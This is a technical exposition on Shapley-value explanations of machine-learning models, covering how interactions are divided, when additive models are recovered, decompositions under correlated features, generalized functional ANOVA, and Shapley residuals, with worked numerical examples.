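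Symmetry alone does not guarantee equal shares of every interaction. In f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2, the two features are not symmetric, since x1 has twice the main effect of x2 at (1, 1). We could divide the interaction in the same 2:1 ratio, so that x1 gets about 2.67 of it and x2 about 1.33. Economists have studied a rule of this kind. It satisfies efficiency and treats identical players equally, but it violates linearity. Linearity requires us to divide each interaction without considering the rest of the model, and within the interaction the two features are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. Someone who thinks main effects should influence the division therefore has a reason to reject linearity rather than symmetry.

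The features are also interchangeable only in a limited sense, because v compares knowing a feature with not knowing it. Suppose the interaction were 4x1x2³, with independent features distributed symmetrically around zero. At (1, 1) it would still equal 4, and each feature would get 2, even though a small change in x2 would affect the interaction three times as much as the same change in x1. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that Shapley values are unrelated to the gradient, contrary to what many people believe.

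A more practical objection is that we often have information from outside the value function. Without symmetry, we can give some orders of arrival more weight than others. Gevaert and Saeys's 2024 paper describes the resulting rules, called random-order values, which still satisfy linearity, dummy and efficiency. Each feature's share of an interaction is then the probability that it arrives last among the features involved. If the features in the four-feature example always arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the attributions are 2, 5, 0 and 6. In the reverse order, x1 gets 12, x2 gets 1, and the others get 0. Both sets add up to 13.

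Frye, Rowat and Feige's asymmetric Shapley values (2020) use causal knowledge to choose the weights. If one feature causes another, there may be a good reason to add the cause first. Equal division seems a sensible default when we know nothing about such relationships. Otherwise, an unequal split may be easier to justify, but we then have to defend the causal order as well as the model.

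## When Shapley values recover an additive model

If a model has no interactions, each feature's Shapley value is its main effect, and the argument about dividing interactions equally doesn't arise. Bordt and von Luxburg proved a more general recovery theorem. An explanation recovers a model if its attributions equal the model's components, up to constants. The theorem also covers models with interactions, as long as the explanation can report interactions of the same order.

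### The theorem

Shapley values assign one number to each feature, so they cannot show an interaction separately. An interaction index also assigns numbers to sets of features. Bordt and von Luxburg consider three such indices: their own n-Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap. The user chooses a maximum order n, and the index assigns a number to every set of up to n features. For n = 1, all three are the ordinary Shapley values.

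Suppose f is a GAM of order n. The theorem says that all three indices of order n give each set S the attribution f_S(x_S), its component in the Shapley-GAM, if either of these conditions holds:

- the value function is interventional, or
- the value function is observational and the features are independent.

The two value functions are the same when features are independent, so in effect this is a theorem about the interventional one.

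For f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 with independent features, each of the three indices of order 2 returns 2, 1 and 4 at (1, 1). The four-feature example needs order 4, which returns 2, 1, 4 and 6. At a lower order, the theorem does not apply, because the indices have to assign the 6 from the four-way interaction to smaller sets of features.

### Proof for a model without interactions

Let f(x) = β0 + g1(x1) + … + gd(xd), and let μ_i be the average of g_i over the data. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the interventional value function is

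v(S) = β0 + sum, over i in S, of g_i(x_i) + sum, over i not in S, of μ_i

Correlation between features makes no difference here, because each μ_i is the average of a function of one feature and so depends only on that feature's own distribution.

When feature i joins a set, g_i(x_i) replaces μ_i and nothing else changes. The feature therefore adds g_i(x_i) − μ_i in every order of arrival, and averaging over the orders gives

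φ_i = g_i(x_i) − μ_i

This is the shape function minus its average. The dividend of {i} is the same number, and all dividends of two or more features are zero. For example, the dividend of features 1 and 2 is [v({1, 2}) − v({2})] − [v({1}) − v(∅)]. Both brackets equal g1(x1) − μ1, so they cancel. In a larger set, we can pair the subsets that differ only in feature 1. Each pair contributes the same amount, with a plus sign for half of the pairs and a minus sign for the other half, so the contributions sum to zero.

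For example, let f = x1² + x2, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and may be correlated. At (2, 1), the values are v(∅) = 1, v({1}) = 4, v({2}) = 2 and v({1, 2}) = 5. In either order, feature 1 adds 3 and feature 2 adds 1. With an observational value function, knowing x1 could also change the expected value of x2, so the amount each feature adds could depend on the order.

Even in a model that is not additive overall, a feature that takes part in no interaction gets only its main effect under the equal-division formula. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) gives this result for boosted trees, where interaction constraints can keep a feature additive. The Shapley values of such a feature follow its partial dependence curve up to a vertical shift. If a lender constrains predicted risk never to rise with income, and income is additive in the model,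 income's Shapley values will never rise with income either.

### Proof for a model with interactions

Let f be a sum of functions g_T, each of at most n features. Any such decomposition works. The interventional value function of f is the sum of the value functions of the g_T, so we can compute the dividends term by term.

If a set S has more than n features, then for any term g_T, S contains some feature i that is not in T, because T has at most n features. Adding i to a subset of S does not change the subset's value for this term, because g_T does not use feature i and the interventional average ignores correlations. The subsets with and without i have opposite signs in the inclusion-exclusion formula, so their values cancel. The dividend of S is therefore zero for every term, and hence for f.

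The Shapley-GAM of f therefore has no components of order above n. Bordt and von Luxburg show that each of the three indices, for a set S of at most n features, has the form

attribution of S = f_S + a weighted sum of the components f_U, where U contains S and has more than n features

The weights differ between the indices, but here every f_U is zero, so only f_S remains. Any other index of this form would also recover the model, so recovery is no reason to prefer one of the three to the others.

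For models with interactions, the recovered components may differ from those the software stores. If a program stores f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 as −2x1 + x2 + 4x1(x2 + 1), an explanation of order 2 still returns 2x1, x2 and 4x1x2 when the features are independent. Purifying the stored components would make them match the explanation in this case, but it might not when the features are correlated.

### The converse

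Suppose the Shapley value of every feature depends only on that feature's own value. By efficiency,

f(x) = v(∅) + φ_1(x1) + … + φ_d(xd)

and this is a GAM of order 1. Together with the theorem, this means that a model is additive exactly when each interventional Shapley value depends only on its own feature. For observational Shapley values, *InstaSHAP* proves that the corresponding class of models is smaller than the class of GAMs when features are correlated.

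### Reading a dependence plot

We can look for interactions in a SHAP dependence plot, which *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents as an alternative to the partial dependence plot. The plot has one point per observation, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis. With exact interventional Shapley values, the points for an additive feature lie on a single curve, so if two points have the same feature value but different Shapley values, the feature must take part in an interaction.

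In the four-feature example, the points at x1 = 1 lie at heights of 5.5, 2.5, 1.5 and −1.5. The points at x3 = 1 lie at 1.5 and −1.5.

The absence of vertical spread is weaker evidence because the plot includes only inputs that occur in the data. If no feature's plot has any spread, the model agrees with some additive function at the plotted points, but not necessarily elsewhere. For example, suppose f = x1x2 and x2 always equals x1, with mean 0 and variance 1. Both features then have the Shapley value (x1² − 1)/2, so neither plot has any spread, even though f is a pure interaction.

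Spread also doesn't show which other features are involved, so people usually colour the points by a second feature. In the 2018 paper's model of mortality over 20 years, the Shapley values of systolic blood pressure varied among people with the same blood pressure, and colouring the points by age suggested that age might explain this. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends confirming such a pattern with SHAP interaction values, which measure the interaction between two features for each person. In the mortality model, the interaction with age accounted for most of the spread.

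*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) warns that colour is less useful for more complex interactions. In the four-feature example, the Shapley value of x3 is 1.5x1x2x3x4. If we colour its plot by x1, both colours appear equally often at both heights. The same happens if we colour by x2 or x4, because the height at a given x3 depends on the product x1x2x4.

Another check, suggested in *InstaSHAP*, is to train a GAM on the same data and see whether it performs as well as the original model. On a dataset of forest cover types, a neural network reached 80.4% accuracy and a GAM of order 1 reached only 72.4%, which suggests that one-feature functions were not enough. But equal accuracy would not show that the original model is additive, since two models can be equally accurate but make different errors. A more informative test, also mentioned in *InstaSHAP*,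 is whether a GAM can reproduce the original model's predictions.

### A check on commuting data

The theorem applies to exact Shapley values, but most software approximates them. Bordt and von Luxburg therefore tested the default version of KernelSHAP on a GAM without interactions. They used the Folktables Travel data, which come from the 2016 US census survey in California and cover 133,549 people. The task is to predict from 10 features whether a person's commute takes longer than 20 minutes.

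The feature POWPUMA is a code for the area where a person works. The GAM's shape function for this feature has steps rather than a smooth slope, and the KernelSHAP values for people in the test set lay almost exactly on it.

Recovering a GAM is an easy test for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a sum of one number per feature to v(S). For a GAM, v(S) already has that form. Averaging over a limited sample of people changes μ_i, but this shifts all the points for a feature by the same amount. The result is a useful check of the software, but we should not expect the same precision for models with interactions.

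### Constants

Shapley values recover g_i(x_i) − μ_i rather than g_i(x_i). *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes the main effects of a GAM as coinciding exactly with the interventional SHAP values, which is true only if each shape function averages zero. With a fixed baseline, Shapley values recover the same curves but subtract each function's value at the baseline instead of its average.

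A feature's Shapley value can have the opposite sign from its term in the model, because it subtracts the term's average. Suppose income adds 0.5 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but adds 0.8 on average over all applicants. The Shapley value of income is then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which means that income raises this applicant's log-odds by less than average.

The constant does not affect comparisons between two people, because it cancels. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) uses this for a weighted naive Bayes classifier, whose log-odds are a sum of one term per feature. With two classes, each term differs from its Shapley value only by a constant, so the distance between any two people is the same whether it is computed from the terms or from the Shapley values.

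### The scale of the explanation

Since a logistic GAM is additive only in the log-odds, Shapley values computed for the probability do not recover its components.

For example, in the earlier model the log-odds are −4 without risk factors, and each of two factors adds 2. Suppose half of all applicants have each factor, independently. On the log-odds scale, the first factor's Shapley value for every applicant who has it is its effect minus its average contribution, 2 − 1 = 1. On the probability scale, it is 15.5 percentage points for an applicant who also has the second factor and 8.6 for one who does not. A dependence plot in probabilities would therefore show vertical spread even though the GAM has no interaction terms.

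*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for a model whose linear output is converted to a probability. A feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature on the linear scale, but on the probability scale it depends on the values of all the features and on their variance, because the average of a curved function changes with the spread of its inputs.

To recover a logistic GAM, we have to average the log-odds themselves, rather than average probabilities and convert the result to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* considers log-odds that are 0 or 4 with equal probability, so their average is 2. The corresponding probabilities are 50% and about 98%, which average to 74%, and the log-odds of 74% are only about 1.05.

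Turning the output into a yes-or-no decision changes the scale again. If a bank declines applicants whose risk of default is above 30%, the two-factor model leads to a refusal only when both factors are present, so the decision has an interaction that the log-odds do not. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that this change also affects how hard Shapley values are to compute. For a GAM built from splines with independent features, exact Shapley values of the numerical output are quick to compute because they need only one average per feature. If the output is a class, the problem becomes #P-complete, as hard as a large family of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm. This is a worst-case result, and rounding the model's coefficients can make the calculation feasible when each feature has only a few possible values.

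### The model and the data

When Shapley values recover an additive model, the explanation matches the model, but the model may not describe the process that produced the data. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several algorithms for training GAMs and found that equally accurate algorithms can learn different or even contradictory models. They also found that GAMs using only a few features can miss patterns in the data and treat rare subpopulations unfairly. Interventional Shapley values would recover the shape functions of each of these models, including the misleading ones.

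Two models can make identical predictions on all available data and still have different interventional Shapley values. Hiabu and colleagues point out that these values also depend on what a model predicts outside the region where data occur. For example, if x1 and x2 are always equal and average zero, the models x1 + x2 and 2x1 give the same prediction for everyone. But at (1, 1), the first model has Shapley values of 1 and 1, and the second has 2 and 0. Both explanations are correct for their own model, and no amount of data from this population could show which model is closer to the truth.

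## Correlated features and the choice of decomposition

When features are independent, one decomposition meets three requirements. Its components come from averaging the model over the absent features, each component averages zero over any of its own features, and different components are orthogonal. Correlation makes these requirements conflict, so we have to give some of them up, and each choice leads to a different decomposition with its own Shapley values.

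When features are correlated, decompositions can conflict because they fill in absent features differently. The interventional average ignores the values of the known features, while the observational average takes them into account.

### An interaction in a plain sum

Take f = x1 + x2, where the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Among cases with a given x1, the average of x2 is ρx1, so the observational value function is:

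- v(∅) = 0
- v({1}) = x1 + ρx1 = (1 + ρ)x1
- v({2}) = (1 + ρ)x2
- v({1, 2}) = x1 + x2

The main effects are therefore (1 + ρ)x1 and (1 + ρ)x2, and the interaction is whatever remains:

x1 + x2 − (1 + ρ)x1 − (1 + ρ)x2 = −ρ(x1 + x2)

The model has no interaction, so this component comes entirely from the correlation. The interventional components are x1, x2 and zero for every ρ.

With ρ = 0.5, the observational main effects at (1, 0) are 1.5 and 0, and the interaction is −0.5. Dividing the interaction equally gives attributions of 1.25 and −0.25, compared with 1 and 0 under the interventional value function. The attribution to x2 is negative even though x2 is at its average and adds nothing to the sum. This is because we expect x2 to be 0.5 once we know that x1 = 1, so learning that it is 0 lowers v from 1.5 to 1. If x2 is added before x1, v stays at 0. Averaging the two changes, −0.5 and 0,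 gives −0.25.

Each observational main effect includes the part of the other feature's effect that its own feature predicts. The two main effects therefore count the shared information twice, and the interaction subtracts the excess. Without the interaction, the main effects add up to 1.5(x1 + x2), which is 50% more than the model's output. When features are independent, the sum of the main effects is the best additive approximation to a model, and its error is the variance of the omitted interactions. *InstaSHAP* notes that this no longer holds when features are correlated.

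### Baseline, marginal and conditional decompositions

Fumagalli and colleagues work out the components of two small models under three value functions. They call the decompositions baseline, marginal (from the interventional value function) and conditional (from the observational one). The first model is linear, β1x1 + β2x2, and the second adds a product term, β12x1x2. For normal features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and a baseline (b1, b2), the components are:

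| Component | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear part: main effect of x1 | β1(x1 − b1) | β1x1 | (β1 + ρβ2)x1 |
| Linear part: interaction | 0 | 0 | −ρ(β2x1 + β1x2) |
| Product term: main effect of x1 | β12b2(x1 − b1) | −β12ρ | β12ρ(x1² − 1) |
| Product term: interaction | β12(x1 − b1)(x2 − b2) | β12(x1x2 + ρ) | β12(x1x2 + ρ − ρx1² − ρx2²) |

To decompose the second model, we add the entries for the linear part and the product term.

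For any linear model, the marginal decomposition equals the baseline decomposition with the mean as the baseline, however strong the correlation. With the product term, the two are no longer equal, although the correlation only shifts the marginal components by a constant. The conditional main effect, however, changes shape, becoming a U-shaped curve when ρ and β12 are positive, because x1x2 tends to be large when x1 is far from zero in either direction.

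The formulas also apply to the earlier model f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 when each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the two agree in three cases out of four. The correlation is then 0.5, and the average of x2 given x1 is again 0.5x1. At (1, 1), where f = 7, we get:

| Decomposition | Constant | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
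| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 and 3 |
| Marginal | 2 | 0 | −1 | 6 | 3 and 2 |
| Conditional | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.75 and 2.25 |

The components in every row add up to 7, but the interaction is twelve times as large in the marginal row as in the conditional one. When features are correlated, a statement like "this prediction is mostly due to an interaction" means little unless it specifies the value function.

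### Averages over inputs that never occur

The main objection to interventional averages is that they evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs. To average over x2, we combine this applicant's x1 with everyone's x2, including values that nobody with this x1 has. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Combining the two independently produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The model had no training data for pregnant men, so its output for them depends on how the learning algorithm happens to extrapolate.

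They studied the consequences for permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when we shuffle one feature's values across cases. The shuffling creates the same kind of mixed inputs as interventional averaging, although permutation importance isn't a Shapley value. In their simulation, the outcome was a linear function of 10 features plus a little noise, and only x1 and x2 were correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. The features x1 to x5 all had the same coefficient, so they should have been equally important.

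Random forests and small neural networks trained on 2,000 cases ranked x1 and x2 above the other three, and often above x9, whose coefficient was 20% larger. The rankings were correct when all the features were independent. Linear models ranked the features correctly in both settings, so the problem requires both correlation and a flexible model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeated the test and again found that unrestricted shuffling gave the wrong importance for x1 and x2 when they were correlated.

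A smaller simulation by Hooker and Mentch shows the mechanism. The outcome depended only on x1, and they trained random forests on 200 points close to the diagonal x1 = x2. Near the data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x1. In the corners without data, they also depended on x2, because the training points that determine a prediction there can be far away in both features. Interventional Shapley values for such a forest could therefore give x2 credit. This would correctly describe the forest as a function, but it would reflect behaviour that rarely affects a real case.

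The earlier models x1 + x2 and 2x1 are the extreme case, where the two features are always equal. Their interventional attributions still differ, but at (1, 1) each feature's observational attribution is 1 in both models, because the observational value function uses only feature combinations that occur.

### Credit for features the model ignores

The same example shows the problem with observational attributions, which give x2 half the credit even though the model 2x1 doesn't use it. The effect is smaller when the correlation is weaker. If f = x1 and ρ = 0.5, the attributions at (1, 1) are 0.75 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

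Fumagalli and colleagues tested this with four normal features, with the same correlation between every pair. The outcome was 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 plus a little noise, so x4 was irrelevant. They fitted a linear model containing the correct terms and explained its prediction at (1, 1, 1, 1). With a correlation of 0.9, the conditional main effects of all four features were about equally large. We can calculate from the formula that knowing only that x1, x2 or x3 is 1 raises the expected output by 6.5, and knowing only that x4 is 1 raises it by about 6.4.

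Defenders of interventional values can also point to the recovery theorem, which guarantees that an additive model keeps its own components however correlated the features are. Those who prefer observational values can reply that no one cares how a model behaves on impossible applicants. According to Herren and colleagues, "True to the Model or True to the Data?" by Chen, Janizek and colleagues responds to the dispute by saying that users have to decide which kind of Shapley value suits their problem, and that nothing is wrong with the general approach.

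This seems right when the question is clear. A lender checking which inputs its model uses should not get an answer that credits an unused postcode. Someone who suspects that the model disadvantages certain postcodes through other features may want that answer. But someone could also reasonably want an explanation that gives no credit to unused features and doesn't rely on impossible inputs, and neither average provides both.

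### Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA

A third option, Giles Hooker's generalized functional ANOVA (2007), keeps the real joint distribution of the features but does not define the components as differences between averages of the model. Instead, the components must add up to f and be hierarchically orthogonal, meaning that each f_S is orthogonal to every function of a smaller subset of the features in S. For example, the product of f_12 and any function of x1 alone must average to zero over the data. Ferrere and colleagues trace this condition to Stone's 1994 work and credit Hooker with restating it as an optimisation problem.

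In other words, if we fix all but one of the features in S, the average of f_S over the matching cases must be zero. This is the usual condition of functional ANOVA when features are independent, but when they are correlated it requires orthogonality only between nested sets. In a model with three features, f_1 is orthogonal to f_12, f_13 and f_123, but it may be correlated with f_2 or f_23, as *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) explains. The variances of the components therefore no longer add up to the variance of the model. For x1 + x2 with ρ = 0.5, the total variance is 3. Each feature contributes 1, and their covariance contributes the remaining 1. Shapley effects divide a model's variance among its inputs, so they have to allocate this shared part.

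We also lose the simple bottom-up recipe. Suppose there are two features and we average f over the cases with a given x1. The interaction disappears, by hierarchical orthogonality, but f_2 does not, because x2 is related to x1. Rearranging gives

f_1(x1) = E[f | x1] − f_∅ − E[f_2(x2) | x1]

where E[f | x1] is the average of f among cases with that x1. The equation for f_2 contains f_1 in the same way, so we have to solve the two together. The observational main effect is this formula without its last term. For f = x1 + x2, the average E[f | x1] is x1 + ρx1, and the last term removes the ρx1 that really belongs to x2. The 2014 paper derives a coupled system of equations for any number of features.

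The decomposition of an additive model therefore has no interactions. If f is a constant plus one function of each feature, we can take the centred functions as main effects and set every interaction to zero. Hierarchical orthogonality requires only that main effects average zero, and zero interactions are orthogonal to everything. If the decomposition is unique, it must be this one. By the same argument, every component involving a feature that f doesn't use is zero, because we can decompose f over the features it does use and set all other components to zero.

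Interactions change with the correlation. For f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 with features that agree in three cases out of four, the components are 2, 2x1, x2 and 4x1x2 − 2. The interaction equals 2 when the features agree and −6 when they disagree, so its average is 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 6 = 0 for either value of x1.

The joint density acts as a weight throughout, so inputs in regions without data get little or no weight. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) notes that this indirectly avoids extrapolation, but that we first have to estimate the density, which is hard with many features.

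### When the components are unique

Hooker's uniqueness result requires the set of possible inputs to be grid-closed, meaning that from any possible input, we can change any one feature alone and reach another possible input. This condition fails if x2 always equals x1. The functions x1 + x2, 2x1 and 2x2 then give three additive decompositions of the same predictions, and hierarchical orthogonality does not determine which one to use.

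Chastaing and colleagues (2011), in *Generalized ANOVA Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, extended the decomposition to a wider class of distributions. As Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, state their condition, there must be a constant C > 0 such that, for every set S,

p(x) ≥ C × p_S(x_S) × p_−S(x_−S)

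Here p is the joint density, p_S is the density of the features in S, and p_−S is the density of the others. For every split of the features into two groups, no combination may be arbitrarily rarer than it would be if the groups were independent. In the example with features equal to ±1, the combination (1, −1) has probability 1/8 instead of 1/4, so C = 1/2 works.

Correlated normal features violate this condition because combinations of values become arbitrarily rare far from the diagonal. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the 2014 paper also constructs its components for normal inputs.

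Even a unique decomposition can be unstable when features are very highly correlated. With ρ = 0.99, the models x1 + x2 and 2x1 each have a unique decomposition, but at (1, 1) the main effects of x1 and x2 are 1 and 1 in the first model and 2 and 0 in the second. The models' predictions differ only by x2 − x1, which has a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with about 2 for the predictions. A small fitting error could therefore move a large amount of credit from one feature to the other.

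### Shapley values from the generalized components

We can get Shapley values from Hooker's decomposition, as from any other, by dividing each component equally among its features. For an additive model, these are the centred shape functions, so the Shapley values for x1 + x2 at (1, 0) are 1 and 0, the same as with the interventional value function. For 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 with the correlated ±1 features, the components at (1, 1) are 2 for x1, 1 for x2 and 2 for their interaction, plus a constant of 2. The Shapley values are therefore 3 and 2, which also match the interventional ones, although the components differ.

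The two do not always match. Let f = x1x2, with normal features and ρ = 0.5. Solving the coupled equations gives main effects of 0.4(x1² − 1) and 0.4(x2² − 1), where 0.4 is ρ/(1 + ρ²). At (2, 0) the prediction is 0 and the average is 0.5, so the attributions must add up to −0.5:

| Decomposition | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
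| Observational | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 and −1.25 |
| Generalized functional ANOVA | 1.2 | −0.4 | −1.3 | 0.55 and −1.05 |

The generalized values are much closer to the observational ones here. When x1 is 2, a large product is likely, and x1 gets credit for that even though the product turned out to be 0. The generalized values therefore differ from interventional values in more than the removal of unrealistic inputs. The objection that observational values mix the model with the data also applies to them in part, but only in models with interactions and only among the features the model uses.

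### Explicit formulas

Hierarchical orthogonality is a condition the components must satisfy, but it doesn't provide a formula for them. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues recently found explicit building blocks for the components, first for features with two values, then for categorical and continuous ones. In each case, they divide a simple function by a probability.

For features equal to ±1, the building block for a set S is

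ψ_S(x) = (product of the features in S) / (2^|S| × p_S(x_S))

where p_S(x_S) is the probability of this combination of values. When we average ψ_S over one of its features under the real distribution, the probability in the denominator cancels. The terms for +1 and −1 are then equal and opposite, so the average is zero whatever the correlations. Each component is a single number times ψ_S. In the running ±1 example, agreeing pairs have probability 3/8 and disagreeing pairs 1/8, so ψ_12 is 2/3 or −2. The interaction of 2 or −6 that we found above is 3ψ_12.

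Ferrere and colleagues prove that this expansion is unique if every combination of values has a positive probability. Real data often violate that assumption. For example, one-hot encoding turns a category such as region into several yes-or-no features, exactly one of which is "yes". For such data, they choose among the possible decompositions with a penalised regression that favours few components. They call this a heuristic and say that no single extension stands out as the best.

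*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) allows any number of categories. The building blocks are again explicit, and their coefficients solve a linear system with one equation for each possible combination of categories. Solving the whole system is practical up to about 10,000 combinations, or 13 yes-or-no features. If only some combinations occur, a smaller set of building blocks is enough, but the decomposition depends on which ones we choose. Ferrere and colleagues prefer those of low order.

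One example is a neural network trained on 784-pixel black-and-white images of handwritten digits. The explanation shows how the pixels of an 8 affect the network's probability that the image is a 3. The strokes on the left, which close the loops of the 8, lower that probability, as expected. But the possible images vastly outnumber the 60,000 in the dataset, so the decomposition is not unique here either.

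For continuous features, Ferrere and colleagues assume that each feature has a bounded range and that the joint density stays between two positive constants throughout the resulting box. This rules out impossible combinations of feature values and normally distributed features. The building blocks are products of Legendre polynomials (a standard family of curves on an interval) divided by the density of the features in S. Every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in these building blocks, and the expansion is stable, meaning that a small change in the function changes the coefficients only slightly. How much they change depends on the density, so nearly identical features are still a problem.

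In a simulation with three correlated features, one of them irrelevant, a simple new estimator that keeps only main effects and pairwise interactions came close to the exact main effects and attributed almost no effect to the irrelevant feature. KernelSHAP and the standard SHAP algorithm for tree models did the same, so the simulation doesn't show that the new estimator is better. On six real datasets with between 768 and 48,842 cases, the estimated components reproduced from 85% to nearly 100% of the variance in the models' predictions. Departures from hierarchical orthogonality were below 0.1 on a scale where 0 means no departure.

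The paper presents the estimator as a proof of concept and gives no bounds on its error. The estimator must estimate the densities before forming the building blocks, so errors in those estimates carry over into the components.

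## What one number per feature leaves out

A feature's Shapley value combines its main effect and its shares of interactions in one number, whichever decomposition we choose. A prediction from d features has up to 2^d − 1 dividends, not counting the constant, and Shapley values reduce them to d numbers. With ten features, up to 1,023 dividends become 10 numbers, so many different models must have the same explanation.

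### Different models with the same Shapley values

At (1, 1, 1, 1), the four-feature model

f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 + 6x1x2x3x4

has Shapley values of 5.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 1.5. So does the additive model

g = 5.5x1 + 4.5x2 + 1.5x3 + 1.5x4

Both models predict 13 at this point and average 0, but they respond very differently when we change the inputs:

| Change from (1, 1, 1, 1) | Prediction of f | Prediction of g |
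|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 13 |
| x1 to −1 | −11 | 2 |
| x2 to −1 | −9 | 4 |
| x3 to −1 | 1 | 10 |
| x3 and x4 to −1 | 13 | 7 |

Changing x3 lowers the prediction by 12 in one model and by 3 in the other. If we also change x4, f's prediction returns to 13, while g's falls further. We can't predict this difference from the four attributions.

A second explanation would distinguish f from g. If x4 changes to −1 and the other features stay the same, the attribution of x3 becomes −1.5 in f but stays at 1.5 in g. By efficiency, the Shapley values at every possible input, together with the average prediction, determine the whole model, but a declined applicant gets only one explanation.

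We can construct other models like g from any model with interactions by removing the interaction among a set of features at this point and dividing it equally among those features' main effects. Each feature gains as a main effect the same amount it loses as its share of the interaction, so its Shapley value doesn't change. Turning f into g takes two such steps, one for the 4 and one for the 6. Each set of two or more features allows one independent adjustment, so a model with d features allows 2^d − d − 1 of them, or 11 for four features.

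Kleinberg and Weiss (1985), in *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value*, showed that two games have the same Shapley values exactly when their difference is a game in which every player's Shapley value is zero. Players can still affect the payoff in such a game. Béal, Manea and colleagues (2018), in *Games with Identical Shapley Values*, describe a "scapegoat game" that pays 1 when all but one member of a group are present and nothing otherwise. In a group of two, the first player to arrive adds 1 and the second takes it away. Each player changes the payoff in every order of arrival, but these changes average to zero, so both Shapley values are zero.

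### Attributions that cancel

The same thing can happen to a feature in a model. In the earlier example from Hiabu and colleagues, m = x1 + x2 + 2x1x2 with a correlation of 0.3, feature 1 gets an attribution of 0 at (1, −0.7) because its main effect and its share of the interaction cancel. The average prediction is 0.6, and learning x1 first raises it to 1. If we learn x2 first, the value is −0.7, and adding x1 lowers it to −1.1. So feature 1 contributes 0.4 in one order and −0.4 in the other, which average to 0. With x2 fixed at −0.7, the model is −0.7 − 0.4x1, so raising x1 by one unit lowers the prediction by 0.4. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't mean the model doesn't use the feature, or that changing it would have no effect. Bordt and von Luxburg note that a feature can also get zero because several interactions with different signs cancel.

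An analyst could discover the effect from a SHAP dependence plot of feature 1. Hiabu and colleagues reply that the plot doesn't correct the misleading value for the individual. That seems right if the individual is the one asking for an explanation.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives a contrived but more worrying example. A model admits applicants whose score, g + d − 2gd, is positive, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. Suppose g and d are independent and average zero. A woman applying to the department with d = 1 scores 0 and the model rejects her, while a man applying there scores 2 and gets in. Gender and department both have a Shapley value of 0 for the woman's score.

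This cancellation depends on which output we explain. If we explain the yes-or-no decision (1 for admission, 0 for rejection) instead of the score, gender and department each get −0.25. That would reveal the effect here, but a change of scale may not reveal such effects in other models.

Cancellation also affects feature rankings. A common measure of importance is the average absolute Shapley value over the data. In f, the absolute values for x1 are 5.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, equally often, so its importance is 2.75. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each component before dividing it, which gives 2 + 4/2 + 6/4 = 5.5. For x3, which has only one component, both measures give 1.5. So x1 is 1.8 or 3.7 times as important as x3, depending on whether its components can cancel.

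### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues propose accompanying each Shapley value with a warning, the Shapley residual, which measures how far the feature is from adding the same amount to every set of other features. The construction comes from *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017).

To compute the residual of feature 1, we list every step that adds one feature to a set and give each step a target. The target is the resulting change in v if the step adds feature 1, and 0 if it adds any other feature. We then find a new game whose changes minimize the sum of squared differences from the targets. Stern and Tettenhorst proved that the value of this game with all features present is the Shapley value of feature 1. The residual is the set of differences between the targets and the new game's changes.

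For m at (1, −0.7), there are four steps:

| Step | Target | Fitted change | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add x1 to the empty set | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Then add x2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Add x2 to the empty set | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Then add x1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

No game can match all four targets, because they add up to 0.4 if x1 comes first and to −0.4 if x2 comes first, while a game has only one value for the full set. The best fit spreads the gap of 0.8 evenly over the four steps, leaving an error of 0.2 in each, and both orders then end at 0, the Shapley value. The norm of the residual is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4. With two features, this norm is always half the absolute value of the interaction.

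We can use residuals to tell f and g apart. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the residual norms for f are about 6.9 for x1 and x2 and 4.4 for x3 and x4, while for g they are all zero. Interactions with opposite signs can make a residual smaller, but they cannot cancel it completely. A residual is zero only if the feature adds the same amount to every set.

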